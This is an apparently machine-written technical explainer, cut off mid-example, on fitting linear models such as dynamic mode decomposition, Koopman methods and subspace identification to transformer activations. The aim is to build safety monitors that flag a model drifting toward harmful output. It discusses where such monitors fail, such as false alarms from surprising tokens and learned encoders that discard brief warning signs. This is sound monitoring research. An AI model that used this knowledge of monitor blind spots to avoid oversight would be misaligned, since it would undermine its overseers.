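# Fitting linear dynamical systems to transformer activations for safety monitoring

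## What would it mean to treat a language model's activations as a dynamical system?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. As the model processes a passage, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Taken in order, these lists resemble readings from a sensor on a machine. Engineers routinely estimate a simple equation that predicts the next sensor reading from the current one, a practice called system identification, and investigate when the machine departs from it. Some researchers have tried the same on neural networks, usually with a linear equation, because linear equations take little computation to fit and mathematicians understand them well. AI safety researchers hope to use such an equation to warn when a model drifts towards false or harmful output.

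How reasonable it is to treat a language model's activations as a dynamical system depends on what the model does between one reading of them and the next. The analogy with a machine is weaker on this point than it looks.

### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, as a worked example. That model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, embeddings of 768 numbers each, and 12 layers. Newer models use longer vectors. *GAVEL* (2026), a paper on rule-based safety monitoring, gives 3,000 to 8,000 numbers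 as typical for models with seven or eight billion parameters.

A layer adds to the vector at each position and never overwrites it. The running total is the residual stream, a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out: the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Every position computes a query, a key and a value; the layer compares a position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted values to the residual stream. The second part, a small feed-forward network (MLP), works on each position alone. Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the vector at token position $t$ after $\ell$ layers. Leaving out normalisation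 steps, the next layer computes

$$a_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}\left(h_1^{\ell},\dots,h_t^{\ell}\right), \qquad h_t^{\ell+1} = a_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}\left(a_t^{\ell}\right).$$

A language model generates text by running this computation in a loop, which *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) describes. The last position's final vector yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software samples one token and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model emits a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The software stores all keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute every earlier position at each step. *TokenGate* (2026) defines the standard terms for the two phases. *Prefill* is the single pass over the prompt that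 fills the cache, and *decode* is the phase that adds one token and one set of cache entries per step.

### State, input, output

A dynamical system has a state, meaning whatever one must know about the past in order to work out the future once the coming inputs are known. The input enters at each step, and the output is what an observer gets to record. With state $x_t$, input $u_t$ and output $y_t$,

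$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t).$$

The system is linear when fixed matrices map the current state $x_t$ and input $u_t$ to the next state, and the current state to the output $y_t$: $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$ and $y_t = C x_t + v_t$, where $w_t$ and $v_t$ are noise and the input term is optional. A monitor here is a program that checks the recorded outputs while the model runs and raises an alarm when they look wrong.

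A system's output is easy to confuse with its state, which can include more. In a house, the reading of a thermometer in one room is an output, while the state includes the temperature of every wall and of the water in the pipes. How well a rule can predict the next reading from the present one alone depends on how much the walls affect the room's temperature.

### Two things called time

Papers that describe transformers as dynamical systems treat either layer depth or token position as time. When time is layer depth, the token position is fixed and the vector changes from layer to layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) takes this view of Llama 3.1 8B, recording the residual stream at the last token before each of the model's 64 half-layers. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) also uses layer depth, fitting a separate linear operator to the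 layer-to-layer steps for each topic of text. For a safety monitor, token position is the more natural choice. The layer is then fixed, and the sequence of vectors $h_1^{\ell}, h_2^{\ell}, h_3^{\ell}, \dots$ is the activation trajectory.

Pakniyat rightly complains that control-theory papers routinely conflate steps through depth with steps over tokens, a difference that matters when fitting one matrix. The sequence of layers is short and deterministic, and each layer has its own weights, so there is no reason for a single rule to hold from bottom to top. Each step in depth is, however, a real computation from one vector to the next. Over tokens, the same weights apply at every step, which suits a fixed matrix, and the sequence can run for thousands of steps with a random draw at each. But the model does not compute $h_{t+1}^{\ell}$ directly from $h_t^{\ell}$.

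From here on, time means token position unless the text says otherwise.

### Generation written as a system

Generation does fit the definition of a dynamical system, exactly, provided one picks the right state. Pakniyat proves that the key-value cache qualifies. If $X_t$ is the cache after $t$ tokens and $w_{t+1}$ is the next token, then

$$X_{t+1} = \varphi(X_t, w_{t+1}), \qquad z_{t+1} = \eta(X_t, w_{t+1}),$$

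where $z_{t+1}$ is the vector of scores for the token after that. The proof turns on a property called causal prefix invariance: a new token leaves every earlier vector, at every layer, exactly as it was. Attention gives zero weight to positions that come later, and all other operations act on one position at a time, so the invariance holds at the embedding and carries up the stack layer by layer. The update $\varphi$ therefore only ever appends.

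*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas et al., 2025) describes decoding in the same form, with the cache as the memory state, the incoming token as the input, and the final layer's residual vector as the output. A vector from a middle layer is also an output, since the network computes it from the old cache and the new token, $h_{t+1}^{\ell} = g_{\ell}(X_t, w_{t+1})$, and a monitor can record it. It is only a small part of the state.

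*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates sizes for Gemma 3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers. Each token adds about 136 KB to the cache, and one residual vector takes 5 KB. After a thousand tokens, the cache is about 27,000 times the size of the single vector that a monitor compares with the next one. These sizes exaggerate the difference in information, because the text determines the cache, and a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most about 17,000 bits, or 2 KB. Counting bits therefore does not rule out a vector that summarises the whole past, but nothing in the architecture requires one.

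Other choices of state are possible. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) use the token string itself. Each step adds one token, which comes either from an outside controller, such as a user typing a prompt, or from the model's own sampling. They point out that this state grows, while most systems in control theory have a state of constant size. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) describes a language model as a discrete-time stochastic system and suggests treating the randomness of sampling as additive noise on a continuous state.

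Qasim and colleagues go further and argue that the residual stream is the model's true state and the cache is redundant, but their result supports a narrower claim. The residual vectors at one layer determine the next-token distribution only when taken at *all* positions, and for a middle layer the guarantee covers only that one prediction. Processing the following token also requires the lower layers' keys and values from earlier positions, which the middle-layer vectors do not directly supply. At layer zero the guarantee extends indefinitely, but the layer-zero vectors are just the embedded text, so using them as the state amounts to Bhargava and colleagues' choice.

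It is true but not very informative to say that a language model is a dynamical system. Pakniyat shows that once the context has a maximum length, generation is a Markov chain on a finite set of possible contexts. The chain is linear in the sense that one fixed matrix advances the probabilities of all its states. But for GPT-2 small, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, the number of states has more than 4,800 digits. It is an open question whether a matrix with a few hundred or a few thousand rows, acting on vectors from one layer, can preserve anything useful about this chain.

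### The missing path within a layer

In the layer equation, the vector $h_{t+1}^{\ell}$ depends on the vectors one layer down, $h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_{t+1}^{\ell-1}$, which depend on vectors from the layer below them, and so on down to the embeddings. The vector $h_t^{\ell}$ never appears in this chain. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) write in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that in a standard transformer "a submodule never looks at its own output".

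*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) lists the only two channels by which one position can affect a later one. Attention carries information from layer $\ell$ at one position to layer $\ell+1$ at later positions, and the sampled token carries information back down to the bottom of the stack. For $h_t^{\ell}$ to influence $h_{t+1}^{\ell}$, its effect must pass through the remaining layers, change the sampled token, and then pass from that token's embedding up to layer $\ell$. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the token carries at most about 17 bits.

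Suppose the model is processing a fixed document, so the next token is already determined, and we add $\delta$ to $h_t^{\ell}$. The vectors at layer $\ell$ do not change at any later position, but a fitted matrix $A$ would predict a change of $A\delta$ at the next one. If the model is instead generating text and always picks the top-scoring token, the effect is usually still zero, because a small change seldom alters which token scores highest. When it does, the later vectors jump. A linear map cannot represent either behaviour.

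Why would such a matrix predict anything, then? Because neighbouring vectors have common causes. The vector $h_t^{\ell-1}$ feeds directly into $h_t^{\ell}$, and through attention it also feeds into $h_{t+1}^{\ell}$. Both positions draw on the same earlier text, and text tends to stay on its subject. The fitted matrix summarises that correlation. It can forecast well on text like the text it came from, in the way that a barometer forecasts rain, but it gives no licence to say what would happen if someone pushed the activations around. (A matrix from layer $\ell$ at one position to layer $\ell+1$ at the next would at least run along a path that exists, though one could not apply it repeatedly at a single layer.)

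The missing path also affects which layers a monitor should record. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue that a model that keeps updating a running fact must store each new version in a deeper layer than the last, until it runs out of layers. A monitor that records only one layer could then miss the fact for most of a passage. Fan and colleagues had already seen the effect of this limit in small models. When tracking a position on a grid through 100 random moves, their standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a version with feedback from high layers to low ones reached 100%. The move to deeper layers is only a tendency. Mozer and colleagues note that some trained models compute the latest value directly from the whole history, without going through the intermediate ones.

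Recurrent networks, the older design for sequences, do compute each hidden state from the previous one, using $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) trained a recurrent network with 256 hidden units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They recorded its states on 64 reviews and used least squares to find the single matrix that best predicted each state from the one before (a variant of dynamic mode decomposition, which they justify using the Koopman operator). Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had a size above 0.99, so close to 1 that the patterns attached to them take about 800 words or more to fade to a hundredth of their strength. Those four patterns tracked positive and negative words. The matrix approximates an update that the network actually computes. Naiman and Azencot add that attention models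 have the same form as recurrent ones. For a decoder-only transformer, that is true only if $h$ stands for the entire cache, and nobody proposes fitting a matrix to the entire cache.

Some newer designs restore the path from one position to the next within a layer. State-space models have this path, and *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) adds recurrence layer by layer to an attention-based design. A fitted matrix might more closely match how these models compute.

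### Why a monitor builder might want the matrix anyway

A simple rule can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't describe how the transformer computes its activations. If the rule predicts activation trajectories fairly well on ordinary text and badly on some worrying kind of text, the size of its prediction error is a usable signal.

A linear predictor adds very little computation. *AERIC* (2026), a system for spotting harmful dialogue as it develops, defines a *same-pass* monitor as one that uses only quantities the model has already computed for the current reply, with no further run of the model and no second model acting as a guard. A linear predictor meets that definition. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a full matrix needs about 17 million multiplications per token, or 0.2% of the roughly eight billion the model itself needs. Projecting the vectors down first,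 as *AERIC* does to 128 dimensions, makes the matrix smaller. The activations may also hold information that the text does not show. *GAVEL* monitors them for this reason, since instructions and intentions can stay latent in the text. A predictor fitted to ordinary text also needs no labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which a probe (a small classifier that reads a property off the activations) normally needs.

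The monitoring idea also appears informally, in a list of suggestions on an AI safety forum. One suggestion is to train a sequence model on a network's activations and send a warning when its prediction error is too large. Another is to distil pieces of the network into simpler models and send a warning when the originals deviate from the copies. A linear dynamical system is about the simplest sequence model that could be used to predict the activations.

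The residual stream vector $h_{t+1}^{\ell}$ contains the embedding of token $t+1$ as one of its summands. When the language model samples at random, the past doesn't fully determine that token, so part of the prediction error only reflects how unexpected the token was. An unusual surname or a switch into French could set off the alarm as readily as a dangerous plan. Giving the fitted model the new token as an input, through the $Bu_t$ term, can remove much of this error, but the fitted model then can't forecast the next activation before the token appears.

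## How do dynamic mode decomposition and Koopman methods fit a linear model?

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the standard method for estimating a matrix like $A$ from recorded vectors when the underlying equations are unknown. It comes from fluid mechanics, where engineers apply it to thousands of snapshots from a camera or simulation to find which swirls in a flow persist and which die out. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, credit it to papers that Peter Schmid published in 2009 and 2010. In its basic form, DMD fits a linear regression of each vector on the one before it, with no intercept, and then computes the eigendecomposition of the regression matrix. Koopman theory gives a partial argument for why this should work on a nonlinear system.

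### The algorithm

*On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013) gives the commonly used version of the method. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the activation vectors at one layer for $m$ successive tokens.

1. Put the vectors side by side in two matrices, the second one step ahead of the first: $X = [x_1 \cdots x_{m-1}]$ and $Y = [x_2 \cdots x_m]$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^*$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure how much of the data lies along each. Keep the $r$ largest.
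3. Form the reduced matrix $\tilde A = U_r^* Y V_r \Sigma_r^{-1}$, which has only $r$ rows and columns.
4. Find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, $\tilde A w_j = \lambda_j w_j$.
5. Turn each eigenvector back into a pattern over the original numbers, $\varphi_j = \frac{1}{\lambda_j} Y V_r \Sigma_r^{-1} w_j$. These patterns are the modes. (An older variant uses $U_r w_j$, which is the same pattern projected onto the space that the columns of $X$ span.)
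6. Find amplitudes $b_j$ such that $\sum_j b_j\varphi_j$ comes as close as possible to $x_1$. The forecast for $k$ steps later is then $x_{1+k} \approx \sum_j b_j \lambda_j^k \varphi_j$.

If step 2 drops only zeros, the $\lambda_j$ are exactly the non-zero eigenvalues of $A = YX^{+}$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. This $A$ minimises the total squared prediction error. If more than one matrix achieves that minimum, $A$ is the smallest of them.

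Engineers need the reduced matrix because a snapshot of a flow can hold a million numbers. Memory is not a problem at 4,096 numbers per vector, but truncating also limits noise. Step 3 divides by the singular values, so it greatly amplifies any noise in directions where the data hardly vary. Colbrook, Drmač and Horning (2025), in *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning*, suggest dropping any singular value below the largest one times a tolerance near the computer's rounding error. That cutoff only protects against rounding error, so noisy activations would need a higher one.

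The algorithm doesn't use the order of the pairs, so one can pool pairs from many texts, as long as the last vector of one text is never paired with the first vector of the next. Tu and colleagues pooled five runs of an experiment on the turbulent wake behind a flat plate. Compared with using a single run, this sharpened the peaks in the spectrum and revealed a fourth harmonic that noise had hidden.

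They also prove that if the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, $A$ maps each one exactly onto its successor, whatever process produced them. A 1,000-token text at a layer of width 4,096 gives only 999 pairs, so the fit would normally be perfect, even if the vectors were shuffled first. Only the error on other texts is evidence of how well the linear model describes the activations.

### A worked example

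Take a system with two numbers and the snapshots $(1, 0)$, $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.77, 0.36)$. Here $X$ is square and invertible, so the pseudoinverse is the ordinary inverse:

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix},\quad Y = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.77 \\ 0.2 & 0.36 \end{bmatrix},\quad A = YX^{-1} = Y\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -4.5 \\ 0 & 5 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & -0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

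The eigenvalues solve $(0.9-\lambda)^2 + 0.04 = 0$, which gives $\lambda = 0.9 \pm 0.2i$. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, and each pair describes one rotating pattern that grows or shrinks as it turns.

The size of the eigenvalue, $|\lambda| = \sqrt{0.85} \approx 0.922$, is the factor by which the pattern shrinks per step. Its angle, $\arctan(0.2/0.9) \approx 0.219$ radians or 12.5 degrees, is how far the pattern turns per step. So

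$$\text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln|\lambda|} \approx 8.5 \text{ steps}, \qquad \text{period} = \frac{2\pi}{|\arg\lambda|} \approx 29 \text{ steps}.$$

The modes are $(1, -i)$ and $(1, i)$, and an amplitude of one half on each reproduces the first snapshot. Adding the two contributions gives $x_{1+k} = 0.922^k\,(\cos 12.5^\circ k,\ \sin 12.5^\circ k)$ after $k$ steps, where each step is one token if the snapshots come from successive tokens. Setting $k = 3$ gives $(0.621, 0.478)$ for the fourth snapshot, the same as multiplying the third by $A$.

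This pattern has a period of 29 steps, but it shrinks to a tenth of its size in that time, so nobody looking at the data would see a cycle. Half-lives are also sensitive to small errors when the eigenvalue is near 1. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a half-life of 69 tokens and one of 0.999 gives 693, so a 1% error in the eigenvalue can change the half-life tenfold.

Truncation can badly distort the fitted model even in this small example. The singular values of $X$ are 1.35 and 0.15, so the second direction holds only about 1% of the data's squared size, and a rule that keeps 98% would drop it. The reduced matrix is then the single number 0.9, so the half-life falls to 6.6 steps and the rotation disappears.

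Climate scientists have used much the same computation since 1989 under the name linear inverse modelling. Tu and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if one subtracts the mean from the data and uses the same directions $U_r$ in both. In linear inverse modelling, $A$ gives the most probable next state of a linear system driven by noise. This interpretation probably suits transformer activations better, because the vector at one token does not produce the vector at the next.

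### The Koopman operator

Suppose the true rule is $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$ and $F$ is nonlinear. In the 1930s Bernard Koopman proposed following functions of the state, called observables, instead of the state itself. An observable $g$ could be one coordinate, the square of a coordinate, or the reading of any instrument. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns $g$ into the function that gives the reading one step later:

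$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

It is linear because adding two readings and then waiting a step gives the same result as waiting first and then adding. For any numbers $\alpha, \beta$ and observables $g, h$,

$$(\mathcal{K}(\alpha g + \beta h))(x) = \alpha\, g(F(x)) + \beta\, h(F(x)) = \alpha(\mathcal{K}g)(x) + \beta(\mathcal{K}h)(x).$$

This line uses no property of $F$, so it holds however nonlinear $F$ is. But there are infinitely many observables, and in general no finite matrix represents $\mathcal{K}$.

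A finite list of functions *closes* under the dynamics if $\mathcal{K}$ turns each of them into a weighted sum of functions on the list. In that case a finite matrix is exact. Take $F(x) = x^2$ for positive $x$. Starting from the function $x$, the operator gives $x^2$, then $x^4$, then $x^8$, and no finite list of powers ever closes. The logarithm closes by itself, since $\ln(x^2) = 2\ln x$. It is an eigenfunction of $\mathcal{K}$ with eigenvalue 2. Whether a finite model is exact therefore depends on the choice of functions as well as on the system. (The logarithm alone is also not enough to forecast $x$ linearly, because $x$ is not a multiple of $\ln x$.)

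In plain DMD, the list contains only the coordinates of $x$, and it closes only if $F$ is linear. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke warn that people commonly assume a useful finite list exists, and that this is often wrong, for instance in chaotic systems that mix their states thoroughly.

For a system with randomness, such as a language model that samples its tokens, $(\mathcal{K}g)(x)$ is defined as the expected value of $g(x_{t+1})$ given $x_t = x$. One can compute this average for the activations at a single layer, given some body of text. But those activations are not the model's full state, so applying the one-step average twice need not give the two-step average. Half-lives and periods rely on applying it repeatedly. An easy test is to fit a separate matrix that predicts ten tokens ahead and compare it with $A^{10}$. If they differ much, the eigenvalues of $A$ describe only one-step behavior.

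### Adding functions by hand, or with a kernel

*A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) introduces extended DMD, which applies the same regression to a longer vector. It replaces each $x_t$ with $\psi(x_t) = (\psi_1(x_t),\dots,\psi_N(x_t))$, where $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N$ is a chosen dictionary of functions, and finds the matrix $K$ that minimises $\sum_t \|\psi(x_{t+1}) - K\psi(x_t)\|^2$. With enough data, $K$ converges to the best approximation of $\mathcal{K}$ that the dictionary allows. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley leave the choice of dictionary as an open question.

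Polynomials are a common choice of features, and sometimes they make the linear model exact. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) gives a system where the next $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_2^2$ and the next $x_2$ is $0.9x_2$ (leaving out an input, discussed below). If $x_2^2$ is added as a third feature, its next value is $0.81x_2^2$. Each feature's next value is then a linear combination of the three current features, so a three-by-three matrix describes the system exactly.

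In another of their examples, by contrast, adding functions to the list increases the error. The next $x_1$ is $0.9x_1$, and the next $x_2$ is $0.4(\sin x_2 + x_1^2) + 0.01x_2^2$. Each function in the list $\{1, x_1, x_1^2\}$ is multiplied by a constant at each step, so the list's error is zero, but it can't be used to predict $x_2$. Adding $x_2$ brings the worst-case relative error over all combinations of the listed functions to 4.8%. Adding $x_2^2$ as well raises it to 82.3%, because the square of the next $x_2$ contains terms such as $\sin^2 x_2$ and $x_1^4$ that the list lacks.

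An average one-step error can hide this. Mezić and colleagues fitted three dictionaries to 25 pairs of states from the Duffing oscillator, a spring-like system with two resting points. Polynomials up to degree four had the lowest average one-step error but still forecast poorly over longer stretches, partly because after one step the predicted value of $x^2$ no longer equals the square of the predicted $x$. The usual fix is to read off the predicted state every few steps and recompute the features from it. This weakness might be acceptable in a monitor that predicts only one token ahead, but not for interpreting the eigenvalues.

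The other obstacle is the number of features. There are about 8.4 million monomials up to degree two in 4,096 variables. Projecting the activations to 128 dimensions first reduces this to 8,385, which is feasible, but the projection may discard the information that made the dynamics predictable.

Kernel DMD avoids computing the features explicitly. It uses a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two states are and equals the inner product of their long, implicit feature vectors. *A Kernel-Based Approach to Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis* (Williams, Rowley and Kevrekidis, 2014) uses this to handle states with very many coordinates. The method in effect uses one function per snapshot, so its matrix has one row and one column per snapshot. For 100,000 tokens, that is ten billion entries, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of tokens unless one approximates.

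Choosing a kernel replaces choosing a dictionary, but the closing problem remains. According to Mezić and colleagues, the function space of the popular Gaussian kernel appears to close only for linear dynamics. For some other kernels, they give error bounds that hold if $F$ is smooth. These bounds shrink as the largest gap between data points shrinks, but halving the gaps in $d$ dimensions takes roughly $2^d$ times as many points. In 128 dimensions, no corpus is large enough unless the activations stay near a surface of much lower dimension.

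### Adding the past

Delay embedding extends the current vector $x_t$ with earlier vectors instead of new functions of $x_t$. It stacks the last $s$ vectors into one long vector, $(x_t, x_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-s+1})$, and applies DMD to the stack. This is also called higher-order DMD because the resulting rule predicts the next vector from several previous ones.

Suppose an instrument records only the first coordinate of the worked example, giving 1, 0.9, 0.77, 0.621. DMD on these single numbers gives a factor of 0.862 per step, which is plain decay with no rotation. But the same numbers obey $s_{t+1} = 1.8s_t - 0.85s_{t-1}$ exactly, and the matrix for that two-step rule has eigenvalues $0.9 \pm 0.2i$ again. The previous reading makes up for the missing coordinate. Tu and colleagues describe a purer case, a standing wave, which is a fixed pattern whose amplitude varies like a cosine. DMD returns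 one real eigenvalue and misses the oscillation entirely. Adding random noise to the data doesn't fix this, but stacking each vector with its successor does.

The assumption here is that enough history pins down whatever the present reading leaves out. For a transformer this is partly plausible. Earlier vectors at the same layer do contain information about the cache that the latest vector may lack, but they can't settle a token still to be sampled. The stack also grows quickly. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers make a matrix with 1.7 billion entries, so here too one would project first. (Subspace identification starts from similar stacks and compresses them into a small hidden state.)

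### Letting a network choose the functions

In a Koopman autoencoder, a neural network learns the dictionary. An encoder maps $x_t$ to a latent vector $z_t$, a matrix $K$ advances $z_t$ by one step, and a decoder maps $Kz_t$ to a prediction of $x_{t+1}$. Training has to penalise both the error in reconstructing $x_t$ from $z_t$ and the gap between $Kz_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, the encoding of $x_{t+1}$. With only the second penalty, the encoder could reach zero loss by mapping every input to zero.

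Milder versions of that failure happen in practice. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* that learned lifts often become unstable or collapse onto a few dominant modes, and that a larger latent space does not necessarily help. They attribute this to training latent vectors to predict each other, which favours persistent patterns, with eigenvalues near 1, at the expense of the rest. They add an entropy term to the training objective that keeps the latent vectors spread over more directions. Collapse would be a particular problem in a safety monitor, because the slow, dominant patterns in a text are plausibly its subject and style, and a collapsed encoder would probably discard a brief sign of trouble.

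In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) fit such a model to the layer-to-layer activations of classifiers for handwritten digits and a toy task. They then edited the linear part to make the network forget a chosen class. This is evidence that a learned lift can be useful across layers in small networks, but it isn't evidence about steps between tokens.

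A learned lift also removes some of the advantages of a linear model. The matrix is still simple, but its eigenvalues describe coordinates that another neural network learned, and the encoder has to run at every token.

### Eigenvalues that mean nothing

Any square matrix has eigenvalues, so DMD and its extensions always return some. When the dictionary doesn't close, some can be spurious, meaning that they correspond to nothing in $\mathcal{K}$. *Beyond expectations* (2023), which extends the analysis to random systems, notes that spurious eigenvalues can keep accumulating as the dictionary grows. According to the guide by Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, this is because the finite approximations converge for each fixed function but not for all functions at once, as eigenvalues require.

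A counter that goes up by one at each step shows how a finite dictionary can give misleading eigenvalues. Let $\psi_j$ be the function that equals 1 when the counter is at $j$ and 0 otherwise, and use the dictionary $\psi_1, \psi_2, \psi_3$. The counter will be at 3 next if it is at 2 now, so $\mathcal{K}$ turns $\psi_3$ into $\psi_2$. Likewise, it turns $\psi_2$ into $\psi_1$ and $\psi_1$ into $\psi_0$, never shrinking any of them. But $\psi_0$ is not in the dictionary and doesn't overlap with any function in it, so least squares replaces it with zero. The fitted matrix therefore has 0 as its only eigenvalue, as if everything died out within three steps. The same is true of the eigenvalue with 300 functions.

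Colbrook and Townsend (2021), in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*, introduced a check called residual DMD. For each eigenvalue $\lambda$ and its function $g$, it asks how well $g$ really does get multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step. With equal weights on the data,

$$\mathrm{res}(\lambda, g)^2 = \frac{\sum_t |g(x_{t+1}) - \lambda g(x_t)|^2}{\sum_t |g(x_t)|^2}.$$

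We discard every pair whose residual exceeds a chosen $\varepsilon$. In the counter example, if each count appears equally often in the data, $\psi_1$ has a residual of 1, a 100% error, so we discard it. For a deterministic system, a residual below $\varepsilon$ keeps the error after $n$ steps to the order of $n\varepsilon$. A residual of 0.01 is therefore fine for forecasting five tokens ahead but not much use for a hundred. The list of remaining eigenvalues may still be incomplete.

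Some DMD software already prints a residual for each mode, but this older residual measures how close the mode is to being an eigenvector of the *fitted matrix*. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke point out that it can never bound the error relative to $\mathcal{K}$. They also warn that if there are as many functions as snapshots, the new residuals are all exactly zero, however bad the model is. This happens in the worked example, which has two functions and two pairs. To avoid the problem, they suggest choosing the functions on one set of snapshots and computing the residuals on another.

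Randomness causes a different problem, which may be the bigger one for language models. Tu and colleagues tried DMD on a single number that is halved at each step and then has random noise added. DMD estimated the factor as 0.55, close to the true 0.5. But even with the exact value, the residual is $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$, because the noise accounts for three quarters of the variance at each step. By the same formula, a genuine mode with eigenvalue 0.99 has a residual of 0.14, so a cutoff of 0.1 would discard a pattern with a half-life of 69 tokens. On activations from sampled text, the residual check alone can't distinguish a spurious eigenvalue from an unpredictable next token, because both can produce a large residual.

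### Adding a known input

Part of that unpredictability goes away if the regression includes the token itself. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, developed the method for systems that someone is steering while recording them, such as an epidemic during a vaccination campaign. The model is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$. Put the inputs side by side in a matrix $\Upsilon$, stack it under $X$, and solve for both matrices in one regression:

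$$[A \;\; B] = Y \begin{bmatrix} X \\ \Upsilon \end{bmatrix}^{+}.$$

A reduced model requires a second singular value decomposition, of $Y$, because the main directions of the stacked matrix mix states with inputs.

Leaving the input out does more than add noise. Suppose the true rule is $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, and the input happens to be $0.3x_t$ plus independent variation. Plain DMD finds a factor of 0.8, while the regression with the input recovers 0.5. Text behaves like this, since the next token depends heavily on what came before. The eigenvalues from plain DMD therefore blend persistence in the activations with persistence in the text, such as a topic word that keeps recurring. (If the input had no independent variation, no regression could tell the two apart.)

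For a transformer, the natural $u_t$ is the embedding of token $t+1$. Proctor and colleagues also treat the case where $B$ is known, in which one subtracts $Bu_t$ from the next vector and fits $A$ to the remainder. For a transformer, it is safer to estimate $B$ than to assume it is the identity. Although the embedding enters the residual stream by addition, the lower layers have already processed the new token by the time the monitor reads its vector.

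Even then, the input term is a crude approximation. Mezić and colleagues give the condition for a linear model with inputs to be exact: the input must be additive and must not directly affect the variables that appear in nonlinear terms. In their example with $x_2^2$, the input is added to $x_1$, so the model is exact. If it were added to $x_2$, the next value of $x_2^2$ would contain the product of $x_2$ and $u$, which no term of the form $Bu$ can represent. Attention contains many such products because it multiplies queries by keys. The word "bank" should shift the activations in one direction after "river" and in another after "loan", but $Bu_t$ shifts them the same way every time.

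A bilinear model, which adds products of state and input, can represent some of this. If the state and input each have 128 dimensions, the products need about two million coefficients. The most general form that Mezić and colleagues describe lets the whole matrix depend on the input, which for a language model would mean a separate matrix for each token in the vocabulary. With 128 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, that would take 1.6 billion coefficients, most of them for tokens that rarely occur.

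## How does subspace identification recover a hidden state, and does a language model have one?

DMD assumes that the recorded vector is the state, but a transformer's activation vector at one layer is only an output. Subspace identification, a family of methods that control engineers developed mainly around 1990, instead estimates a separate hidden state from how past recordings predict future ones, then fits the matrices to that state. Nobody seems to have tried it on a transformer's activations. The closest results concern language models' output probabilities, which behave roughly as if they came from a hidden state that updates linearly, with a different matrix for each token.

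### A model with a hidden state

The full state-space model adds one term, $D u_t$, to the linear system defined earlier, so that an input can affect the reading directly:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + D u_t + v_t.$$

For a monitor, $y_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and $u_t$ is that token's embedding. The matrix $D$ describes how the embedding directly affects the activation at the same token, and $B$ describes how it affects later activations through the hidden state. The noise $w_t$ disturbs the state, so its effects carry over to later tokens, while $v_t$ affects only the measurement at token $t$. Plain DMD is the special case in which $C$ is the identity and there are no inputs and no measurement noise.

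*Subspace Identification for Linear Systems* (Van Overschee and De Moor, 1996), the standard book on the subject, defines the problem as finding how many numbers the state needs (the *order*), the four matrices, and the covariances of the noise from only the recorded inputs and outputs. The state need not correspond to anything physical. In the book's main industrial example, engineers fed random-looking signals into a factory process that makes glass tubes, recorded the diameter and thickness of the tubes, and fitted a model to the recordings. The model contained no physics of solidifying glass, but a controller designed from it halved the variance of the diameter. Someone building a monitor could likewise ignore what the state means, as long as the predictions are good.

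### A state with one number

Suppose a hidden number halves at each step and the readings are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Arrange them in a Hankel matrix, in which each row is the row above moved along by one step:

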